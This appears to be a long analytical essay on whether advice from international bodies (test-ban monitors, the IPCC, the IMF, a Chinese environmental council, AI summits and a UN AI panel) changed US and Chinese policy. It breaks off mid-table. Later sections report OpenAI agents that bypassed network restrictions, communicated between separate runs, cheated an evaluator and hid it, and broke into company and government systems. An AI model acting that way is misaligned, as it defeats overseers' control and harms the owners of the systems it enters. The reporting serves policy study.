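Experts on nuclear test bans had to answer a narrower question, whether a country could test a bomb underground without anyone noticing. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and agreed on the design of a worldwide monitoring network. Within months, American underground explosions produced weaker signals than expected, so the network would miss larger tests than the scientists had thought. The agreement lost much of its authority in Washington, and the test ban of 1963 left out underground tests.

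The Group of Scientific Experts, which the disarmament conference in Geneva set up in 1976 on a Swedish proposal, took a slower approach. Governments nominated the experts, who spent twenty years working out how countries could share data from their earthquake stations. They ran three worldwide trials, beginning in 1984, 1991 and 1995, in which stations recorded real earthquakes and explosions and sent the data to common centres. When a method failed, the experts could see this and change it. They did not advise on whether to ban nuclear tests. American and Soviet specialists did not have to trust each other's opinions, because each side could analyse the same recordings.

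The group's work gave governments much of the design for the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which they negotiated between 1994 and 1996. The system now has about 300 stations and laboratories, and it detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

The Group of Scientific Experts had less success in getting the United States to ratify the test-ban treaty. The United States signed it in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents still doubted that the monitoring network could detect very small tests, and worried about keeping old American weapons reliable without testing. The group's work could reduce the first concern but not the second. Nor did it cause the United States to stop testing, since Congress had imposed a moratorium in 1992, before the treaty talks began.

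### The climate panel and its line-by-line approval

Benedick drew on the ozone talks when he suggested an international body to assess climate change. In 1987 the main climate assessments came from a small group of largely self-selected scientists, and he thought governments would respect a larger panel that they had set up themselves. Some Reagan administration officials who usually opposed environmental measures supported him because they expected the panel to give governments more control over the science. Environmental groups opposed the idea for the same reason. WMO and UNEP created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988.

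The panel's authors review published research, revise their chapters after comments from other experts and from governments, and write a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then meet with the authors for several days to approve the summary. The chair puts each sentence on a screen, and delegates can ask for changes until nobody objects. The authors can reject any wording that contradicts their chapters.

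A government cannot easily dismiss the summary as foreign opinion, since its own delegates approved every sentence. The approval procedure also lets any government delay or remove a sentence it dislikes. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates struck out charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. Robert Stavins, an American economist who had led work on the chapter about international cooperation, complained that they had cut about three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. The charts and the fuller discussion stayed in the published chapters, but few ministers read those.

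The procedure has weakened the panel's advice on who should act more than its findings on the climate. In 1995 governments, including the American government, approved a sentence saying that the evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on the climate, and in 2021 they approved one calling that influence "unequivocal".

### Why the assessments did not settle American policy

American governments have often accepted the panel's science but refused the policy. In 1992 the United States became the first industrialised country to ratify the UN climate convention, after ensuring it contained no binding limits on emissions. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or impose limits on rich countries alone. The Kyoto Protocol, which governments agreed that December, set no limits for China or India. President Clinton never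 sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

Sunstein explains this with the same reasoning as for ozone. Influential economic studies suggested that Kyoto would cost the United States much more than it gained, even if every other party complied. The lawyer Daniel Magraw replied that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change (Magraw, 2008), and that far more activities cause it than ever used CFCs. Sunstein's argument requires only that politicians believed the studies, not that the studies were right. But it explains later policy less well, because American policy has changed with the party in the White House, faster than the science or the cost estimates changed.

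The assessments did once influence American law. In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which obliged it to regulate emissions from new cars. It relied heavily on assessments by the IPCC and American scientific bodies, and a federal appeals court upheld its use of them in 2012. In February 2026 the EPA repealed the finding, arguing mainly that the Clean Air Act had never given it the power to regulate cars for this purpose, an argument that stronger evidence of warming would not have answered.

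The American government has meanwhile withdrawn from the panel's work. In October 2018, under President Trump, it let the panel approve a report on 1.5°C of warming but said this did not mean it endorsed the findings. Two months later it joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in preventing a UN climate conference from "welcoming" the report. In February 2025 Trump's second administration kept its delegates away from the panel's meeting in Hangzhou and ended the contract for staff who supported an American co-chair. In January 2026 Trump ordered officials to leave a list of bodies that included the IPCC and the climate convention.

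American scientists still take part. A group of universities began nominating authors when the government stopped, and other countries can approve a summary without the United States. But the panel no longer has an American delegation that has to read each sentence and decide whether it can object.

### Conditions that separate the cases

Four conditions help to explain why some findings led to lasting policy:

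| | Ozone | Missile defences | Nuclear test monitoring | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting | Low | Negative, since both sides saved money | Low, though some feared for old weapons | High and spread across the economy |
| Firms with substitutes | The main producer expected to sell them | None needed | None needed | Mostly different firms from those that would lose |
| A test others can repeat | Yes, measurements of ozone and chlorine | No, a theory about how leaders behave | Yes, trials with shared recordings | Yes for past warming, less so for future damage |
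| A rival who also gains | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but Kyoto did not bind China |
| American policy | Kept | Kept for 30 years | Signed but never ratified | Repeatedly reversed |

Repeatable tests did not guarantee success. Climate scientists and the Group of Scientific Experts had them but achieved less than the strategists of the 1960s, who got a treaty without them. The tests were most useful for settling narrow disputes between governments that already had some reason to agree. How little governments had to give up explains the record better, but the test ban shows that even an undemanding agreement can fail in the US Senate.

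Four cases are too few to rank the conditions confidently, and conditions that fit are easy to find once the outcomes are known. The years since Kyoto provide a partial test of Sunstein's prediction that the United States would accept limits on greenhouse gases only if the perceived costs fell or the perceived benefits rose. The cost of solar power has since fallen by about 90%. Congress passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022 but began to withdraw them in 2025.

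The difference between ozone and climate may lie in who owns the substitute. DuPont expected to replace its CFCs with a more expensive product of its own, so it had a reason to lobby for the change. American oil and coal companies would mostly lose their customers to other firms, and China makes most of the world's solar panels.

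## Foreign and international advice to China

When an international body criticises the United States, American senators, prosecutors and campaigners can quote the criticism in public. China has no opposition party to quote it, and its government largely decides which foreign reports reach its citizens. Outside advice can still help one part of the government in an argument with another, but most of those arguments are private. China also had few specialists in finance, environmental policy or arms control when it began to open to the world around 1980, so foreign advisers had more to teach Beijing than they had to teach Washington.

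### Six years of advice on the renminbi

A cheap currency makes a country's exports cheaper abroad and its imports more expensive at home. For about a decade China held its currency, the renminbi or yuan, at roughly 8.3 to the dollar. According to a speech by one of its officials (IMF 2007), the IMF began urging China in 1999 to let the exchange rate move more freely, before anyone questioned its level. The managing director met Premier Wen Jiabao on three trips and pressed the point each time. In June 2005 IMF staff wrote that delay was becoming more costly, and in July China gave up the fixed rate and let the renminbi rise slightly.

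China therefore answered the advice and adopted part of it. But the advice was six years old by then, and other pressures were newer. In April 2005 the US Senate had voted 67 to 33 against dropping a bill to impose a 27.5% tariff on Chinese goods unless the renminbi rose. China's central bank was also struggling to restrain credit, which is harder under a fixed exchange rate. Either pressure could explain the timing better than the IMF's report.

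Michael Mussa, a former chief economist of the IMF, complained that the IMF spoke too vaguely about the renminbi. An IMF official replied that most of the work happened out of public view because a trusted adviser could not work any other way. Outsiders cannot check this claim, but a researcher with access to the Chinese central bank's files could look for IMF papers that the bank's officials used against ministries that defended exporters.

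### How China changed its reviewer

On 15 June 2007 the IMF's Executive Board replaced its thirty-year-old rules on exchange rates. The old rules told members not to manipulate their currencies for competitive advantage, which required the IMF to judge a government's intentions. The new rules added that members should avoid exchange rate policies that cause "external instability", whatever their purpose. *A Flop and a Debacle*, a history based on interviews and confidential documents, describes the decision as an attempt to prod countries with seriously misvalued currencies, above all China, into action.

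China fought over the text and won some changes. Earlier drafts treated "fundamental exchange rate misalignment" as a sign of instability. According to the Bretton Woods Project's *Heated exchanges over exchange rates* (2007), the final version only lists it among the situations that call for a closer look, and gives members the benefit of any reasonable doubt. China opposed the decision anyway, and its central bank published its objections five days later (Chee and Tan, *China Criticizes IMF Decision on Exchange-Rate Surveillance*, 2007). The bank asked the IMF to watch more closely the issuers of the world's reserve currencies, chiefly the United States.

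The IMF then completed no consultation with China in 2007 or 2008, and accounts of the reason differ. City AM's *IMF to begin discussions on its delayed review of China's economy* reported that China had blocked the review. *IMF avoids friction over yuan*, a Reuters report in The Irish Times, said that China was so angry that it withheld cooperation. In the IMF's *Transcript of a Press Teleconference Call with International Monetary Fund Officials* (2009), IMF officials denied that China had blocked the Board meeting. They blamed the financial crisis and an internal debate about how to apply labels such as "fundamental misalignment", and said that other countries' reviews had been late for similar reasons. The two accounts are fairly compatible, because the label mattered more to China than to any other country.

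China got what it wanted in either case. In June 2009 the IMF dropped the labels, and in July the Board concluded the consultation. China refused to publish that year's staff report but released the next one, as *China Agrees to Release IMF Article IV Report* (2010) records. The staff continued to call the renminbi undervalued, while the Board's public summaries were milder:

| Consultation | IMF staff | The Board's public summary |
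|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Substantially undervalued | "Some" directors agreed |
| 2010 | Substantially undervalued, by 5–27% depending on the method | "Several" directors thought it undervalued, and others disputed the staff's view |
| 2025 | Undervalued by 12–21% | Called for a more flexible exchange rate, without mentioning undervaluation |

The range for 2010 comes from Eswar Prasad, a former IMF official whom Reuters interviewed. He saw the milder summary as a softening of the Board's position. China had just let the renminbi move against the dollar again after holding it steady for 23 months, but the currency had risen by only 0.7%.

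By then China also had leverage over the IMF, having bought $50 billion of its notes in 2009 to strengthen the Fund's finances. Kruck and Zangl's *The Adjustment of International Institutions to Global Power Shifts* cites 2012 as an example of bargaining by threat, in which China reached an agreement with the United States on more even-handed surveillance by threatening to withdraw from the IMF's effort to contain the financial crisis. In June that year China pledged a further $43 billion, and in July the Board replaced the 2007 decision with one that widened the IMF's attention from exchange rates to any domestic policy that affects other countries.

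China's demand had merit, because the financial crisis had started in the United States and IMF staff had failed to foresee it. The new decision also gave the IMF its legal basis for criticising American tariffs in 2026. The decision was better for other countries than the OECD's exemption of American companies from its minimum tax, but in both cases a powerful state changed the terms of its own review.

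### The 2026 estimate

The IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) concluded that the renminbi was undervalued by 12.1% to 20.7%. It put China's current account surplus (roughly exports minus imports, plus net income from abroad) at 3.2% of GDP after adjusting for the business cycle, 2.3 percentage points above the 0.9% it considered appropriate. It assumed that each 1% rise in the currency's real value (its value after allowing for differences in inflation) would cut the surplus by 0.14% of GDP, which implies an undervaluation of 16.4%, the middle of the range. Gaps of 1.7 and 2.9 points give the two ends of the range.

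The estimate depends heavily on this method. Two other IMF models, which estimate the exchange rate directly, put the undervaluation at only about 6%. The renminbi's real value had fallen by about 14% since 2021, mostly because prices rose more slowly in China than elsewhere.

China's representative on the Board rejected the assessment, arguing that companies had inflated the surplus by shipping goods early to avoid American tariffs, and that the IMF's model ignored capital flows. The staff had acknowledged the uncertainty about early shipments and promised to look again once they had full-year data. In July they raised the estimate to 21.3%, from 8.5% a year earlier, according to OMFIF's *IMF and exchange rates* (2026). The same IMF report put the dollar about 20% too high, so China had little basis for saying that the IMF had criticised only its currency.

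IMF staff set out the February estimate in an appendix, where few people outside the field would have noticed it. Mühleisen (2026), in *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice*, points out that the findings on China did not reach the managing director's main speech before the spring meetings or the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. Mark Sobel, who wrote the OMFIF article, thinks the IMF shied away from discussing even the July figures. Other economists, including Gita Gopinath, regard the emphasis on the currency as a distraction from the domestic policies behind China's surplus. IMF staff themselves recommended mainly domestic measures, such as higher social spending and less support for industry.

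IMF staff called China's uptake of past advice "mixed". Their clearest success was a higher retirement age, which China began to phase in from 2025. But the Communist Party had promised in 2013 to raise it gradually, so the IMF did not put it on the agenda. China also planned to end export tax rebates on more than 200 products in April 2026, in line with the IMF's advice to scale back industrial policy, but it was also trying to stop ruinous price wars between Chinese manufacturers. On AI, the IMF's Board only welcomed China's progress and called for policies that use the technology's potential while limiting its risks.

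### A council that the government invited

In 1992 the Chinese government approved a permanent body to advise it on the environment, the China Council for International Cooperation on Environment and Development (CCICED). Its members are Chinese and foreign officials, researchers, and leaders of companies and campaign groups. A vice-premier has usually chaired it. Teams of Chinese and foreign experts write studies, and the annual general meeting discusses them and agrees on recommendations. Under the procedure in CCICED (2026), the Ministry of Ecology and Environment passes the recommendations to China's leaders.

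This arrangement avoids several problems the IMF faces. Because Chinese experts help write the recommendations, a minister can adopt one without giving in to foreigners. The recommendations also go straight to people who can act on them. And the environment ministry, which often has to argue with provinces and ministries that want faster growth, can cite a paper with international names on it.

The Council also reports on its own influence. CCICED's *Progress on Environment and Development Policies in China* (2025) presents Chinese policy alongside the Council's recommendations. CCICED's *Endeavoring for China's Environment and Development Transformation* describes the recommendations as a "direct catalyst" for China's shift towards what the government calls high-quality development. At the Council's 2022 meeting, many participants traced China's environmental commitments to its work, according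 to IISD's *Summary report, 13–16 June 2022* (2022). IISD, a Canadian research institute, is not a neutral source because it hosts the Council's international support office.

A match between a recommendation and a later policy does not by itself pass the counterfactual test, since ministries may have drafted the policy before the Council's experts began work. In 2009, for example, a Council task force urged China to set targets for reducing carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output. That November the government announced a cut of 40–45% by 2020, and its five-year plans have included such targets ever since. This passes the test of lasting adoption, which most American examples failed. But President Hu Jintao had already promised the United Nations a "notable" cut in September, before the Council's annual meeting, and Chinese energy researchers had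 been working on targets too.

Still, the Council could have had influence before its report came out. Chinese members of a joint study can take an idea back to their ministry long before anyone publishes a recommendation, so the usual comparison of dates may give the Council too little credit. To settle this, a researcher would need the ministry's drafts from before each study began and a list of the recommendations that were never adopted. The best evidence would be a recommendation that the environment ministry first opposed and later adopted, but the Council's public claims include no such case.

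The Council's position also limits what it is likely to recommend. The government approved the Council and has officials on it, so foreign members have good reason to choose subjects on which China might change its policy. The Council is therefore useful for improving policies the government already wants, but poorly suited to telling the government that it has made a serious mistake.

### What Chinese diplomats learned

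Alastair Iain Johnston's *Social States* (2008) is the most careful study of whether international bodies can change Chinese officials' minds. He examined China's participation in security institutions from 1980 to 2000, focusing on cases in which China accepted limits on its military power without large rewards or threats. He interviewed Chinese and foreign officials and specialists and compared their accounts with China's changing positions. He looked for three processes: copying others, seeking approval, and being persuaded.

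China began by copying other countries. It joined the disarmament conference in Geneva in 1980 with little expertise. To take part, its diplomats had to learn the conference's procedures and vocabulary, and the government had to train specialists. In 1997 the foreign ministry created a department for arms control. Nobody had to change their beliefs at this stage, but China now had officials whose careers depended on arms control.

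Johnston found evidence that China sought approval in the talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. By 1996 China had tested 45 nuclear weapons and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban would preserve a large American lead in experience. China wanted an exception for peaceful explosions but dropped this demand in June 1996. It also wanted on-site inspections to require a two-thirds majority but settled for 30 votes out of 51. Officials told Johnston that they worried about China's image, particularly among developing countries, if it obstructed the treaty.

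Johnston found his best evidence of persuasion in the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum that Southeast Asian countries founded in 1994. Chinese officials first suspected that the United States would use it against them. After a few years, those who dealt with the forum were defending regional security talks inside their own government, in terms they had not used before. Johnston expected persuasion to work best in a small group that decides by consensus and exists mainly to talk, and the forum fitted this description fairly well. Influence through approval, by contrast, needs a large audience that can see how each country behaves.

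### Learning or self-interest?

The alternative explanation is that China acted in its own interest. It carried out a series of nuclear tests before stopping in July 1996, so it may have finished the work it most needed. The test ban would also constrain India, its neighbour and rival. The regional forum required very little, and the language of mutual security that Chinese diplomats adopted was useful for criticising American alliances in Asia.

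Self-interest does not fully explain China's conduct on the nuclear test ban. In August 1996 India blocked the treaty in Geneva. A government that only wanted to avoid limits could have used India's refusal as a reason not to sign, but China voted for the treaty at the United Nations and signed it on the day it opened for signature. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it. China has announced no test since July 1996, so it has kept to the treaty's most important part, the ban on testing, for thirty years.

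The two explanations make different predictions about the regional forum. If officials learned from the meetings, those who attended should think differently from colleagues of the same rank who did not, and should continue to do so in their next jobs. If China was following its interests, the whole government should shift when its incentives change, regardless of who attended. Johnston's interviews give some support to the first prediction, but the later record supports the second. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled against China's claims in the South China Sea. China had refused to take part, and it rejected the ruling despite having attended regional meetings for twenty years.

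Johnston's evidence therefore supports the limited claim that regular contact changed how some Chinese officials thought and helped bring about agreements that required moderate sacrifices from China. His interviewees also had an interest in telling a foreign scholar that China had acted responsibly, and his study ends in 2000, when China was much weaker and had more to learn.

### Status, private advice and public grades

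The clearest case of China changing policy to gain status involved the IMF. China wanted the renminbi to join the basket of major currencies that determines the value of the IMF's reserve asset. An article in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, predicted that the prospect of joining would encourage reform. In October 2015 China removed its formal ceiling on bank deposit rates, a step IMF staff had recommended for years, and adopted a stricter IMF standard for publishing economic data. The IMF's board voted to admit the renminbi on 30 November.

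China's central bank already wanted many of these reforms, and the goal of joining the IMF's currency basket helped it argue for them to other parts of the government. But the IMF could withhold membership, so it was using leverage as well as giving advice. China tightened its controls on money leaving the country in late 2016, soon after the renminbi joined, though the improvements in data lasted better.

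Joint studies and private talks have a longer record in Beijing than status does as a means of influence, but their effect is harder to prove because the evidence stays inside the government. They have at least kept discussions going. The China Council has lasted 34 years, through several changes of leadership, whereas after the IMF tried in 2007 to publicly label China's currency, two years passed without a completed consultation.

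Public grades have a poorer record, with some exceptions. China rose from 78th to 31st in the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking between the 2018 and 2020 editions, after Beijing and Shanghai simplified permits for businesses. But Bank staff had altered data in the ranking in China's favour. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force gave China its lowest grade on company ownership, the same grade it had given the United States. China began to collect owners' details in November 2024. Its central bank, which leads the country's work with the task force, helped to write the rules and already wanted banks to know who owned their customers.

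The task force's grade went to an institution that could use it and did not depend on a public campaign in China. The World Health Organization's warnings about SARS in 2003 worked more publicly, but they also frightened away travellers and investors. Public criticism from a rival government is more likely to backfire, as it did in Gruffydd-Jones's research.

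## What international bodies have told the leading AI states, and what those states did

International bodies have advised governments on AI for only about seven years, so little of their advice is old enough to show whether any resulting change lasted, but the oldest piece has been the most successful.

### A definition that Congress copied

In May 2019 the OECD's members and six other countries adopted principles for AI. They agreed, among other things, that AI systems should respect human rights and work safely, and that someone should be accountable for what the systems do. The first Trump administration supported the text, and Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, spoke in favour of it in Paris. In June the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.

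Principles this general are almost impossible to break, which also makes their influence hard to trace. The influence of the OECD's definition of AI is easier to trace. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which organises federal AI research, became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the same defence bill as the company-ownership law. Its definition of AI shares 22 consecutive words with the OECD's, including "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Congress could have reused the definition it wrote in 2018, so the OECD passes the counterfactual test, at least on the wording.

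The OECD's definition has also lasted. President Biden's main order on AI and President Trump's January 2025 order replacing Biden's policy both used it. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, that order did not change the legal definition, so the OECD's words now define "Super Intelligence".

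The United States gave up nothing by adopting the OECD's definition, because it imposes no duty on anyone and governments and companies all gain from using the same words. Americans also sat on the expert group that drafted it. When the OECD revised the definition in November 2023, the European Union used much of the new wording in its AI Act, and Colorado used similar wording in a state law. Congress kept the 2019 version.

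The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, named the OECD as a source for the definition of an AI system in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework, but did not object to the definition.

### A code that began in Washington

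The G7 started work on advanced AI in May 2023 at its summit in Hiroshima. On 30 October it published a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for AI developers, such as testing models before release, watching for misuse afterwards and publishing what a model can and cannot do.

When the United States endorsed the G7's code in October 2023, it was largely endorsing what it had already asked of its own companies. In July, the Biden administration had obtained voluntary commitments on testing and disclosure from seven AI companies. Eight more, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, according to a White House fact sheet that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

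In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme for the code. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they test and secure their models, and the OECD publishes the answers without checking them. Twenty organisations submitted answers that spring, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

By then the companies were more interested than their government. In its AI action plan of July 2025, the Trump administration named the UN, the OECD and the G7 among the bodies that had proposed rules for AI, and complained that too many such efforts promoted burdensome regulation and vague "codes of conduct". The plan is one of the few American policy documents on AI to discuss these bodies by name.

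### Four summits

In November 2023 Britain invited governments and AI companies to Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety. The United States, China and 26 other countries signed its declaration, accepting that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish limits on the risks they would accept. They included the Chinese developer Zhipu, but the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement.

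About sixty countries, including China, signed the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. The United States had signed the Bletchley declaration but refused this one, even though the hosts had softened the message. The American election three months earlier explains the change better than anything in the text. The Paris declaration hardly mentioned catastrophic harm, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity.

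Kratsios, by now the president's science adviser, led the American delegation to the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. His speech covered "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The administration offered American technology to its allies instead. It still joined more than eighty countries, including China, in signing the final declaration, which contained no specific duties. The United States seems willing to sign a declaration on AI that requires nothing of it and creates no supervisory body.

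### A yearly report and a group of testing centres

The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a scientific assessment from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to develop modern AI. About a hundred experts worked on the assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*, which came out in January 2025, with a second edition in February 2026. American officials commented on drafts of the second edition, but the US government declined to back it.

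At a session in New Delhi, Bengio highlighted a change since the first edition. AI agents could now work for long periods, use credentials and the internet, and interact with one another, which left people with less oversight (Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026)). The warning came early enough to be useful, three months before agents that OpenAI was testing began to do much the same things in ways nobody had intended.

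The report did reach one American legislature. In June 2025 an expert group advising California's governor published a study of frontier AI that used the international report as evidence about the risks. State senator Scott Wiener based a bill on the group's advice, and it became law that September. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and explain in it how they use national and international standards. They must also report serious safety incidents to a state office.

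Wiener already wanted such a law and had carried a stricter bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed. The report probably helped by giving the experts an agreed set of facts. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California, so a law there covers much of frontier AI development without a vote in Congress. The federal government has been trying to stop state AI laws, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court.

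Britain and the United States also announced national AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of these institutes in San Francisco. The United States chaired the network, and China was not a member. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it the added task of resisting foreign regulation of American technology.

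CAISI has since become more important at home. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to share early versions of their models with the government for CAISI to evaluate before release (GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). The institute has survived a change of government, but little of the credit belongs to the Bletchley summit, which mainly provided a date for announcing the institute. Biden's order of 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, had already given NIST much of the work.

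### The UN's scientific panel

The United States did not oppose the UN panel on AI when the General Assembly created it without a vote on 26 August 2025. The American position hardened the following month, when Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. When the Assembly voted on the panel's 40 members in February 2026, China voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

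According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), governments do not approve the panel's findings line by line, as they do the climate panel's, and the UN does not review them. This prevents governments from cutting sentences, but it also means that no American official has to read a draft. The panel may not make recommendations, and it covers only non-military uses of AI.

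Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, chair the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's abilities. It also describes a problem for governments, which need evidence before they act but may find it is too late by the time the evidence is clear.

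The report was meant for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to every country, which opened in Geneva on 6 July. Delegates had five days to read the report, which covered seven subjects, from economics to child safety. They could not have turned it into rules there, because the dialogue is a forum for discussing cooperation and exchanging lessons. The second dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

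### The September brief

Events gave the panel a much narrower subject. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests took a series of unauthorized actions with no human directing the individual steps. They bypassed network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

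On 21 September the panel published an unedited brief on the incident so that leaders arriving for the General Assembly could have it. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for it: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system. The panel gave no probability for a more serious loss of control, but concluded that stopping these agents did not show that people could control more capable ones.

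The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, presents its advice as options, listing approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt. The main ones are incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. The panel adds that no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern, which is an argument for sharing reports across borders.

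In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected ordinary legal liability. The panel had said that OpenAI's case showed a neglect of basic cybersecurity, but it called the agents' goals the graver concern. A regulator who accepts the critics' view would start with the company's duties, while one who accepts the panel's would also want changes in how developers train agents.

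### Trump, Xi and the brief

The brief got attention quickly. On the day it came out, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to Aguirre (2026) in *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called on the leading AI countries to share information about emerging risks and proposed an international framework for managing them.

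Later that day, Trump said the United States totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). He compared the warnings about AI to those about climate change, which he also dismisses (AFP in The New Indian Express, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026). He was answering Guterres and the other leaders. The panel had not proposed any scheme, and the American government does not appear to have replied to its findings.

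China's response was friendlier but required no concessions. *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reported the brief the same day and repeated its main warnings. But the story was in English, for foreign readers, and it concerned a failure at an American company. A better test will be how China responds when the panel examines a failure at a Chinese company.

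China has said for years that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Its action plan of July 2025 supported the panel and the dialogue before either existed. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. Working through the UN suits China because it does not belong to the G7 or the OECD, and most UN members are developing countries, whose support it seeks by offering help with AI. China also wants a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai.

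Chinese officials show signs of taking the panel's subject seriously. In mid-November an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes the China scholar Matt Sheehan, who called this the strongest such language in an outlet this authoritative. The article did not call for slowing down. The panel deserves little credit for the concern, because a Chinese government-backed safety framework had already warned about loss of control in September 2025, before the panel had any members.

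Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November and said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short record of the meeting gives little more detail. The only guardrail either American described is therefore outside the panel's mandate. It resembles what Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons.

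### Scores for the United States

| Advice | Heard | Answered | Cited at home | Adopted | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition, 2019 | Yes | Yes, endorsed | Yes, by NIST | Yes, in a federal law | Yes, under three presidencies |
| G7 code and reporting, 2023–25 | Yes | Yes, endorsed and later criticised | Yes, mostly as a bad example | By some companies | Companies reported after the government lost interest |
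| Summit declarations, 2023–26 | Yes | Signed three, refused one | Little | A testing institute, already planned | Yes, renamed |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025–26 | Yes | Commented, then withheld its backing | Yes, in California | In part, in California | Too early to say |
| Network of institutes, 2024 | Yes | Yes, as its first chair | Little | Joint testing work | Yes, with a narrower mission |
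| UN panel, 2026 | Probably | Voted against its members, no reply on findings | Yes, by campaigners | No | – |

China would score better in the second column, since it signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi and voted for the panel, but no better in the fourth. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, before the first summit, and the government wrote them mainly for its own purposes, including control of political content.

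### Eight days in September

The hardest case to judge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with Trump on 29 September, eight days after the panel's brief. Basu describes a one-page text that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Through it, the US government endorsed two of the practices that the panel had listed, shortly after rejecting international control.

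The US government already had most of the parts. It had used voluntary commitments from AI companies since 2023. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from groups that want stronger AI policy, complained on 9 September that the framework was secret. The government was also a large customer of AI companies. In May the Pentagon had agreed with eight of them to use their models on classified networks (White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026)).

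Pressure to slow AI development also began before the brief. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Early in September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Hyams, *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, 2026). Amodei then called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. By 14 September, these fears had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's next meeting with Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

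Between the brief and the accord, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, dates this to the two weeks before the signing. A president would hear about a break-in at a federal agency without a panel of scientists. Basu, too, presents the accord as Washington's response to the run of safety failures.

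If the brief had shaped the accord, the text should contain something that the White House was unlikely to have thought of by itself. The brief's options can be compared with what reporters described:

| Option in the panel's brief | In the accord | Likely source without the panel |
|---|---|---|
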